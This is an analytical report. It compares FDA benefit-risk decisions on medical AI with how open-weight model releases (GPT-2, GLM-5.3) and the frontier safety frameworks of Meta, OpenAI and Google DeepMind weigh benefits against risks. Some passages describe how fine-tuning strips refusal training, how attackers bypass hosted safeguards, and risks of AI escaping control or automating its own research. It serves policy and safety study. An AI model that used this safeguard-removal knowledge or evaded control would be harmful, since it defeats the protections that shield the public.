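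Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and 50 of them see a specialist that year and are correctly diagnosed. If all 1,000 also use IDx-DR, it detects about 44 of the other 50. The six it misses would have gone undetected that year anyway, so they are not an added harm. It also misses about six of the 50 who would have seen a specialist, and these patients are worse off if they skip the appointment because of a clear result. The device therefore adds about 44 detected cases and up to six new misses. However, the 44 were not seeing an eye doctor, and some may ignore the referral. If half do, the gain falls to 22.

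This also helps explain why IDx-DR passed when the hypothetical breast cancer test might not, even though IDx-DR missed 13% of cases and the breast test would miss only 3%. Many people who use IDx-DR would otherwise have had no examination that year, whereas the breast test would replace a biopsy that the women were about to have.

The evidence had weak points. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. Another 35 patients had no complete expert grading, and if all of them had the condition, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The FDA reports this worst case in its summary, but not in the benefit-risk section. The trial also did not measure whether patients kept their sight. Preventing vision loss depends on patients attending the referral and getting treatment in time, so the FDA calls it a "potential" benefit.

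Later devices could build on the decision. According to Innolitics, a new version of IDx-DR got 510(k) clearance in 2021 without new clinical data because the company could refer to the original trial. Clearance based on equivalence can still involve new trials. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) reported three trials with more than 1,200 patients for AEYE-DS, which has the same purpose.

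The DeepView system helps doctors judge which burns are unlikely to heal within 21 days. In its De Novo decision on DeepView in the second quarter of 2026, the FDA required evidence that doctors assess burns better with the software than without it, as well as accuracy figures, according to a briefing by Innolitics. The FDA's IDx-DR determination did not include this kind of comparison with existing care.

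### Why a defined intended use makes the weighing easier

IDx-DR was relatively easy to judge because it has one use. The FDA weighs a device's benefits and risks within its intended use, which for IDx-DR is detecting one disease in adults with diabetes, with one model of camera. Its table of risks therefore needed only three entries: false positives, false negatives and poor photographs. The outcome was also measurable, because experts could establish who had the disease, and there was a known alternative, the yearly eye examination.

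The developer of a general-purpose model can also state an intended use, but this does very little to restrict what people can do with the model. Misusing IDx-DR can at worst produce a meaningless result from the wrong photograph, while someone who misuses a general-purpose model might get working malware, whatever its documented purpose. Filters and monitoring can narrow the range of uses, but only while the developer hosts the model.

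A general-purpose chatbot lacks the other advantages too. A trial can measure how well a model reads an X-ray, but no single trial covers tutoring, programming, companionship and fraud. The alternative to using the chatbot also varies by user. Without it, one person with chest pain would call a doctor, while another would search the web or do nothing. A developer would need a separate baseline for each important use, and would then have to add up benefits and harms that differ from one another far more than a biopsy differs from a delayed diagnosis.

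Consent is another difference. The patient who might benefit from IDx-DR is also the one who might get a false result, and can decline the test. The FDA can therefore take patients' preferences seriously, and treats a risk as unreasonable only if no reasonable patients would accept it for the benefit. A hospital attacked with a model's help never agreed to the model's release, and surveying the model's users would not show how much risk the hospital would accept.

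The rule against theoretical risks would also work badly for the most capable models. A developer that followed it strictly could ignore a type of catastrophe that has never happened, unless it had scientific evidence that its model made one more likely. It would also have to ignore hopes of future cures. Excluding both is less even-handed than it looks, because patients are no worse off than before if a cure turns out not to exist, whereas waiting for proof of a catastrophe could mean waiting until it happens.

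### Devices built on generative models

Generative models, which produce open-ended text or images, bring some of these problems into medicine. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. It is unclear how this fits with the clearance of UpDoc's software in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the software as a fixed medical protocol with a conversational interface, so the agency may not count it as generative.

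A device built on a general model can still have a narrow purpose. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reported the 510(k) clearance of software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Experts can check these marks much as they checked IDx-DR's results.

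The FDA is still asking for advice on devices with more open-ended outputs. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no change of policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, says formal policy could be months or years away.

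The paper's risk grid rates software on how independently it acts, from giving general information to treating patients by itself, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. According to Innolitics, the paper's examples include suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which is low-risk, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, which is high-risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice any less directive. Unlike Seattle's grid, which leads to a decision about release, this one would determine how much evidence a company needs. It has no axis for likelihood, so a company can still need strong evidence when a severe error would be rare.

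Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the paper suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. A company would first run benchmarks to test whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose and admits uncertainty. It would then confirm the results in more realistic tests, ranging from studies of old patient records to, in some cases, a prospective trial. Excessive caution, such as refusing legitimate questions or sending everyone to the emergency department, also counts as a failure, comparable to IDx-DR's needless referrals.

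The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, argues that a trial tests only one version of a model at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that no trial would predict. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that the standards for it were still too loose. This approach makes most sense when early harms are small and the company can quickly withdraw or correct the device. It is much harder to defend for a device that could kill its first few users, or for software that people can keep running after the company withdraws it.

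The agency is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, which lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice.

Many of these devices will depend on a model from another company, which can change it without the device maker's agreement. The discussion paper would leave the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, not only the model inside it. Model developers could file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to cite, but the filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Filing would be voluntary, and the paper acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose.

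General-purpose commercial chatbots are largely outside this system, even though people use them for health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. A company that sells a chatbot as a therapist may need to show the FDA that its benefits outweigh its risks, but a general-purpose chatbot can have the same conversations without FDA review.

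## Open-weight models: comparing added risk with added benefit

The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't have to convince a regulator, and can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. Developers, researchers and a US government agency have tried to make the release decision manageable by estimating how much a release adds to existing benefits and risks.

### GPT-2: a release in four steps

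OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest version at first. Larger versions tend to write better text, and OpenAI planned to learn from each release before deciding whether to publish the next.

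| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) covers both benefits and harms. For benefits, it reports that people were already using GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar, write fiction and poetry, and build games and chatbots. One group had made a proof-of-concept medical question-answering system. OpenAI took the variety of these uses as a sign that larger versions would bring further benefits, but it did not estimate how much more a novelist or programmer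 would gain from the 1.5-billion-parameter model than from the 774-million-parameter one.

To assess the risk of harm, OpenAI divided potential attackers into three groups: people with few skills, people able to build a product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It watched online forums where the first two groups might gather. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no actual misuse, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to lack the skill to carry out their ideas, and OpenAI thought that press coverage had prompted much of the talk. The company acknowledged that it could not observe the third group this way, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

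The most useful evidence came from Cornell University, one of four research partners. Researchers there picked the most readable fake news stories written by GPT-2 and asked people to judge them. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and stories from the two largest models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. The 774-million-parameter model was already public when OpenAI decided whether to release the largest one, so the result suggested that releasing it would add little to the danger of fake news. A follow-up without hand-picked stories found that the largest model's output was generally more credible than the 774-million model's, but the improvement was smaller than the one between the 355-million and 774-million models.

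OpenAI was also encouraged by its detector, which recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy. That figure comes from a test in which half the texts were machine-written. If 100 of a website's 10,000 posts were machine-written, a detector with a 5% error rate on both kinds of text would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 human posts. OpenAI expected websites to need other signals as well, such as how fast an account posts.

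By November, withholding the full version of GPT-2 would have prevented less harm than it might have in February. Students had replicated GPT-2 independently, and one group had published a similar model, partly to show that doing so was feasible. OpenAI released the full version, citing its positive uses, minimal evidence of planned misuse and research on detection. It also admitted that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been difficult, and called for "principled decision-making frameworks".

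### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, supplied part of such a framework. They had noticed that people arguing about open models often disagreed because they were answering different questions. One researcher would show that a model could explain how to do something dangerous, and another would reply that the same explanation was on Wikipedia. Their method has six steps, which they tried out on the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

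| Step | What the analyst does | Their answer for finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Say who would do what, and with which resources | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to search for flaws automatically |
| 2. Existing risk | Describe the danger without open models | Attackers already have free search tools, and need only one flaw to succeed |
| 3. Existing defences | Describe the protection already in place | Defenders use the same kind of tools, protect systems in layers and pay people who report flaws |
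| 4. Marginal risk | Look for evidence that open models add to the danger | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defence | Ask how defenders could respond to the added danger | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty | State the assumptions behind the conclusion | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically |

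"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that the marginal risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities was low. Using the same steps, it found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. People could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and there were already victims. A single risk score for openness would hide this difference.

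Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left something out. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had made society less safe, but they did not conclude that those studies were wrong.

Later readers need step 6 to know when to stop trusting the result. For example, the finding on software flaws applied to early 2024 and depended on models not becoming good enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

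The added risk of an open release also depends on the baseline, which can be a world with no such model or the same model offered as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, because users can sometimes get around its safeguards too. The more easily they can do so, the less risk the developer adds by publishing the weights.

Kapoor and colleagues describe five benefits of open models. These models let more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, help companies build new products, speed up research, make outside scrutiny easier, and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. But their method covers only risk. They say it cannot settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and ignores the downsides of not releasing a model. An analyst could partly fill this gap by assessing benefits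 in a similar way, asking who would gain, what they can already use, and what evidence shows that the new model would be better. The analyst would measure both risks and benefits against the same baseline.

### The American review that reached no verdict

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared the benefits and risks of open models in a 2024 report ordered by President Biden. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* reviewed four areas: public safety; geopolitics; society and well-being; and competition, innovation and research. It found possible benefits and harms across them. For example, open models could give universities, charities and small companies access to AI that they would otherwise have to rent from a large firm, but could also help teenagers make fake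 videos of their classmates.

NTIA would not say whether the added risks or the added benefits were greater, either overall or within a single area. Models were changing too fast to extrapolate from current ones, and even with a perfect forecast of their abilities, the added risks and benefits would have been extremely hard to quantify. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* gives two deeper reasons. Effects depend on how people use a model, which no laboratory test can fully predict, and some effects harm one person and benefit another.

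The agency ended with questions it could not answer. It asked whether open weights help cyberattacks more than they help research on cyber defence, whether they contribute more to safety research than to misuse, and whether they lead to more discrimination than research on bias can correct. Each of these questions compares two quantities that nobody had measured, and more time would help answer some of them. The last question was how to weigh all of this against the spread of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. More data would not answer it, because the answer depends on how much one kind of good should count against another kind of harm.

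NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and collect evidence for possible action later. It proposed "leading indicators", or early warning signs, such as the abilities of the best closed models, because open models could be expected to match them within months or years. Organisations that commented on the review estimated the gap at six months to a year and a half.

The government now does at least some monitoring of this kind, though not necessarily because of NTIA's advice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the standards agency NIST, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier,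 so anyone watching closed models had about four months' warning of an open model with similar cyber abilities.

CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the model became available for anyone to download. The results could help people prepare for GLM-5.2 and think about its successors, but they came too late to affect its release. They concern abilities and safeguards, while answering NTIA's questions requires evidence about what defenders and researchers gain. By August, the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

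### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published release rules for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) limits the rules to models near the frontier of ability, so that small developers can carry on as before. Z.AI had experience of the problem when it helped to write the rules, but its reputation also depends on publishing weights.

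The framework starts with four groups of benefits:

- **Transparency and oversight.** Outsiders can check a developer's claims and test a model with the same tools an attacker would use.
- **Research.** Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and other scientists can repeat an experiment only if the model stays available.
- **Adoption and innovation.** A hospital can keep patient data on its own computers, a security team can adapt a model to its own network, and speakers of a neglected language can train a model to use it.
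- **Diffusion of power.** More countries and companies can build AI, and have a say in how it develops.

To set risk thresholds, a developer considers four dimensions. *Deployment environment* is where people will use the model and under what supervision. *Threat source* is who or what might cause harm, including accidents. *Enabling capability* is what the model can do for someone who wants to cause harm, and *societal resilience* is how well society can prevent such harm or recover from it. The model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed societal resilience. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable next year if defences improve.

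The result is one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that users have stripped of safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with additional measures by the developer and the platforms that distribute the model | Release in stages, give access to vetted users, or host the model while considering whether to publish the weights |
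| Red | The model has crossed a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release |

The zones depend on risk alone, so a very useful model and a nearly useless one with the same risk end up in the same zone. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit when choosing how to release a model, but they expect different people to reach different conclusions and give no rule for weighing the two. Benefits to defenders affect the zones indirectly, since an open model that helps people secure their software also raises resilience, but benefits to doctors, teachers and translators mostly have no such effect.

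The framework also leaves out the risk that a model escapes human control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release increases it. That seems premature, because a developer can shut down a hosted model that starts behaving dangerously, but not thousands of downloaded copies.

### Why irreversibility calls for stricter thresholds

A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

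They argue in part that publishing a model's weights removes most safeguards. In the earlier example of a model that finds security flaws, a filter cut the expected harm from $700,000 to $140,000 a year. Publishing the weights could raise it back to $700,000. A developer that will accept no more than $200,000 a year can host this model but not publish it. It could publish only a model whose risk before safeguards was less than a third of this one's.

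An open-weight model keeps its refusal training after release, but further training can remove it. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples undid attempts to delete dangerous knowledge from it. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data works better, though someone can still give the finished model the missing information. One competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which unskilled users can then use.

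A developer therefore has to test the most dangerous version that others could make, as well as the version it plans to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight release. Its researchers adapted the model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared the result with existing open and closed models to estimate how much danger the release could add. This is a harder test than checking whether the ordinary version refuses bad requests, but it could still underestimate the danger if future attackers are more capable than the testers.

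The other part of the argument concerns what a developer might learn by waiting. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that publishing a model would do $100 million of good on balance, and a 5% chance that it would do $1 billion of harm. The expected value of publishing now is $95 million minus $50 million, or $45 million, so an ordinary benefit-risk analysis favours release. But suppose that a delay for further tests would cost $10 million in lost benefits and would reveal half of the harmful cases in time. The expected value of waiting is:

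(0.95 × $90 million) − (0.05 × 0.5 × $1 billion) = $60.5 million

Waiting is better, although immediate release passed the test. The delay is worth its cost if the tests would catch at least about one in five harmful cases. If they would catch none, waiting loses $9.5 million and brings no benefit. The developer would have less reason to wait with a hosted model, because it could release the model immediately and withdraw it as soon as problems appeared.

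### GLM-5.3: security partners first, then everyone

Z.AI had faced such a decision three months before it published the framework. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, this ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded the later stages of training. Axios reported that Z.AI had also trained the model on cyber tasks, so only the extent of the ability was a surprise.

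Z.AI first let vetted security partners use the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights on 28 August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, had trained it to reject malicious tasks, and planned to limit its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

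**How much risk did the weights add?** The model card has enough data for a rough answer, though the answer changes with the baseline:

| Test | GLM-5.2, open since June | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

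Compared with the best closed models, GLM-5.3 added almost nothing to the ability to find flaws and was well behind at building attacks. Compared with what people could already download from Z.AI, it was slightly better at finding flaws and completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. It also completed nearly twice as many of those tasks as Kimi K3, another open-weight model, which completed 70.

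The open-weight baseline is more relevant for most attackers. The model card labels the closed model Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen give the same scores for Mythos 5, a version without cyber safeguards that only vetted organisations can use. A criminal who can't access Mythos 5 gains nothing from it. The marginal risk of publishing GLM-5.3 was therefore probably substantial for building attacks, even though the model did not advance the frontier.

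These results also show that the cyber finding of Kapoor and colleagues quickly became outdated. Their step 4 listed no known cases of attackers succeeding with open models. By August 2026, researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums had discussed how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Neither report measures how much damage open models have added.

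The two GLM models have the same base model, and Z.AI attributes every gain to later training. A team with enough skill and computing power could therefore turn the GLM-5.2 weights, published in June, into something much more dangerous. This is what Tse and colleagues mean by judging a model on what others could extract from it. It also complicates the comparison, because some of the danger of GLM-5.3 was already latent in GLM-5.2. A few well-funded attackers might have reached a similar level without Z.AI's help, but publishing GLM-5.3 made that level available to everyone else without the extra training.

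Z.AI presented the release of the weights as a benefit to defenders. It wrote that the world has open attack surfaces and "must also have an open shield." It said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

These are real benefits, but Z.AI did not need to publish GLM-5.3's weights to achieve them, since it found the flaws itself and could run the scans on its own servers. A better example of the benefit of open weights is Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed American models refused to help. This shows the value of open models in general, but Hugging Face already had GLM-5.2, so it is unclear how much a stronger one would have added.

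The added benefit of the weights is what defenders can do with them that they could not do with GLM-5.2 or with vetted access to GLM-5.3. This benefit may be large for small security teams that would never pass vetting or that can't send confidential code to a Chinese company. Z.AI made this argument in general terms, but the figures it offered don't measure the added benefit.

**Limits of the staged release.** Z.AI acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model. People who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines don't have to use Z.AI's request screening or monitoring. Running a model with 753 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, is expensive enough to deter casual attackers, at least until someone hosts an altered copy for them.

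The licence also requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. This affects a few large cloud companies, which are among the least likely to ignore misuse. It does not cover criminal groups, which fall below the revenue threshold and would ignore the licence anyway.

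That leaves two weeks in which Z.AI could test the model and its partners could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. This head start was worth something, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a repair once it is available. It was also short compared with earlier releases, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released over nine months. Solaiman wrote that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

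Z.AI had also announced in advance that it would release the weights. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's launch post as promising them "in two weeks after launch", and they came out on schedule. Z.AI could have broken its promise if the tests had gone badly, but a staged release works best when the developer says beforehand what result would stop it. The model card gives the benchmark scores but not the safety evaluation results or the level of risk Z.AI would accept. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of choosing between release channels, but don't assign the model to a zone. Z.AI presumably considered even altered versions of the model acceptable, since it released the weights without restrictions, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

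According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their models with the strongest cyber abilities and have no date for ending the restriction, whereas Z.AI's limits were temporary. The open-ended restriction keeps more control over the models but leaves two American companies to decide who counts as a defender.

### Small increases add up

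Every method described so far compares a release with what already exists, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. GLM-5.2, for example, became part of the baseline for GLM-5.3, which is now part of the baseline for later models. If developers approve each model because it adds only a little risk, the total risk can grow without limit and without anyone having approved it.

Suppose a developer will publish a model only if it raises the harm from cyberattacks by no more than 10% over the current level. Ten models in a row could each raise harm by exactly 10% and pass, but together they would raise it by about 159% (1.1^10 ≈ 2.59). The same rule would have rejected a single model that raised harm by that much.

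The problem gets worse when developers can choose their baseline. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 improves on GLM-5.2 by 233% but on Kimi K3 by only 86%. A developer can therefore make its model appear to add less risk by waiting for a competitor to publish first, even though the model has not changed.

Tse and colleagues accept the objection and respond that developers should periodically review whether the overall trend calls for a different release threshold. A review could tighten the rules for future models but not undo earlier releases, and the framework doesn't specify how large a cumulative increase should trigger a change. A single company's review also has little effect if its competitors carry on as before. A public body such as CAISI is better placed to add up the effects of everyone's releases, though it would need the power to act on the total.

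Another possible answer is to fix the baseline at a date. In the example above, a rule that total harm may not rise more than 50% above its January level would stop the fifth release, which would bring the increase to 61%. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every month. If four similar models are already public, refusing to publish the fifth prevents very little harm and still gives up its benefits. Absolute limits, such as the framework's red lines, have the same drawback once another developer has crossed them.

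Defenders of marginal risk can also argue that defences accumulate. The models that make attacks easier also help people find and repair flaws, and those repairs last. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this in step 5. If defences improve by more than 10% between releases, ten small increases need not leave anyone worse off. This is a good reply only if someone has measured the improvement rather than assumed it. It also works better for software, which companies can update in days, than for biological threats, where a new vaccine or a stockpile of masks takes much longer.

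The argument that withholding a model is pointless when others exist is strongest for the direct harm of one release and weaker once indirect effects are counted. A published model gives other developers something to build on, makes their next release look like a smaller step, and adds to the pressure on them to publish. In 2019, OpenAI observed that the effect of one company's decision often depends on what others do, and asked laboratories to talk to each other before releasing models. A full estimate of marginal risk would include the later releases that a model makes more likely. This is a reason to scrutinise arguments based on the existence of other models closely, and Anthropic's policy includes a special procedure for them.

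## Where benefits enter the release rules of Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) both date from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. All three companies set their limits by risk, and benefits have a much smaller place:

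| Question | Meta | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks does the company assess? | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up its own improvement | Severe risks from powerful abilities, including misalignment and automated AI research |
| What stops a release? | Risk that stays above "moderate" after safeguards | Safeguards that do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Lack of an approved safety case |
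| Where do benefits come in? | In the plan for each model, before testing | In the choice of safeguards and of who gets access | In the aims of the framework |
| Who decides? | The Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

### Meta: benefits in the plan, risk in the decision

Meta published its first set of rules, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. It based the thresholds on how much a model would help someone carry out a particular catastrophic attack, such as one with a biological weapon. In the announcement, Meta said that the framework "takes into account the benefits of the technology we're developing". ConductAtlas' *Benefits Consideration in Risk Framework*, an entry from a service that tracks company policies, points out that Meta did not specify who assesses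 the benefits, how they measure them or how much benefits count against risks.

In April 2026 Meta replaced these rules with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as significantly updated and more rigorous. The new framework adds loss of control to the list of risks and gives benefits a small but definite role as an input to the risk assessment. When Meta plans a model, it writes down the abilities it expects, the type of release, the intended uses and the "anticipated benefits". It then looks for comparable models and uses their test results to help predict the new model's risks and the tests and safeguards it will need.

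The later steps concern risk. Meta tests the model without safeguards and classes it as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A model is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for example by making it much cheaper to break into a well-run company's network than it would be without frontier AI. Meta may release such a model only if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, or if it would enable one that nothing else could and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. Meta may continue developing a critical model only if the risk is acceptable.

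Meta has applied these rules at least twice. It justified the launch of Muse Spark in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* by finding the residual risk acceptable. In July 2026, the next version reached the high threshold before safeguards, according to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, "and we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1". The stated reason for the release was that the risk was low enough, so a much less useful model with the same risk would also have passed.

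Meta can consider benefits at the end of the process. In a note on models with moderate or lower risk, it writes that final decisions "may also consider additional factors" outside the framework. These could include benefits to the public, but also revenue or a competitor's launch date. The Chief AI Officer, who hears the arguments for a launch and approves releases, also oversees all testing and safeguarding of the model, including the work that could produce evidence against releasing it.

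### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented one.

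| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
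| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do severe damage even before release if someone stole it or it acted on its own. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

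OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reads two reports before a release decision, one on the model's abilities and one on the safeguards and the residual risk. It can recommend release or ask for more tests or better safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI quantified the harm but not the probability it would tolerate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Two executives could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and both comply with the framework.

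OpenAI introduces each of the three abilities with a benefit as well as a danger. Biological skill can lead to cures, for instance, and cyber skill can protect vulnerable systems. Benefits enter the decision only in that the Safety Advisory Group should try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". If two filters are equally good at stopping attackers, the group should prefer the one that blocks fewer biologists. But a model's usefulness can't make up for inadequate safeguards.

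### When a competitor releases first

OpenAI's safeguards do less good if attackers can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. The framework therefore has a clause on marginal risk, which lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and three further conditions apply:

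- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. The last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 65%. The first condition might not, because some attackers would stay with OpenAI's model out of habit or convenience, and more of them would succeed. If several companies had only the last condition, they could all drop almost to the level of the least careful one. How far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards therefore depends largely on how strictly it interprets "meaningfully", which it does not define.

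Even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The thresholds depend less on competitors' releases. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release in 2026 cannot make the model look less dangerous. Meta likewise compares with what would be possible without frontier AI. Both comparisons keep each release from becoming the baseline for the next, but this can still happen at OpenAI when the group decides which safeguards are enough.

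### What Google DeepMind means by acceptable risk

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In April 2026 it added a second set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body has reviewed and approved a safety case for it.

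In a post on the previous version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described assessments that identify risks, analyse the model's abilities and end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". These steps do not include weighing benefits, but a risk can be acceptable either because it is too small to need justifying or because the benefits make a larger risk worth taking. In the second case the company has weighed benefits, even if it did not write them down.

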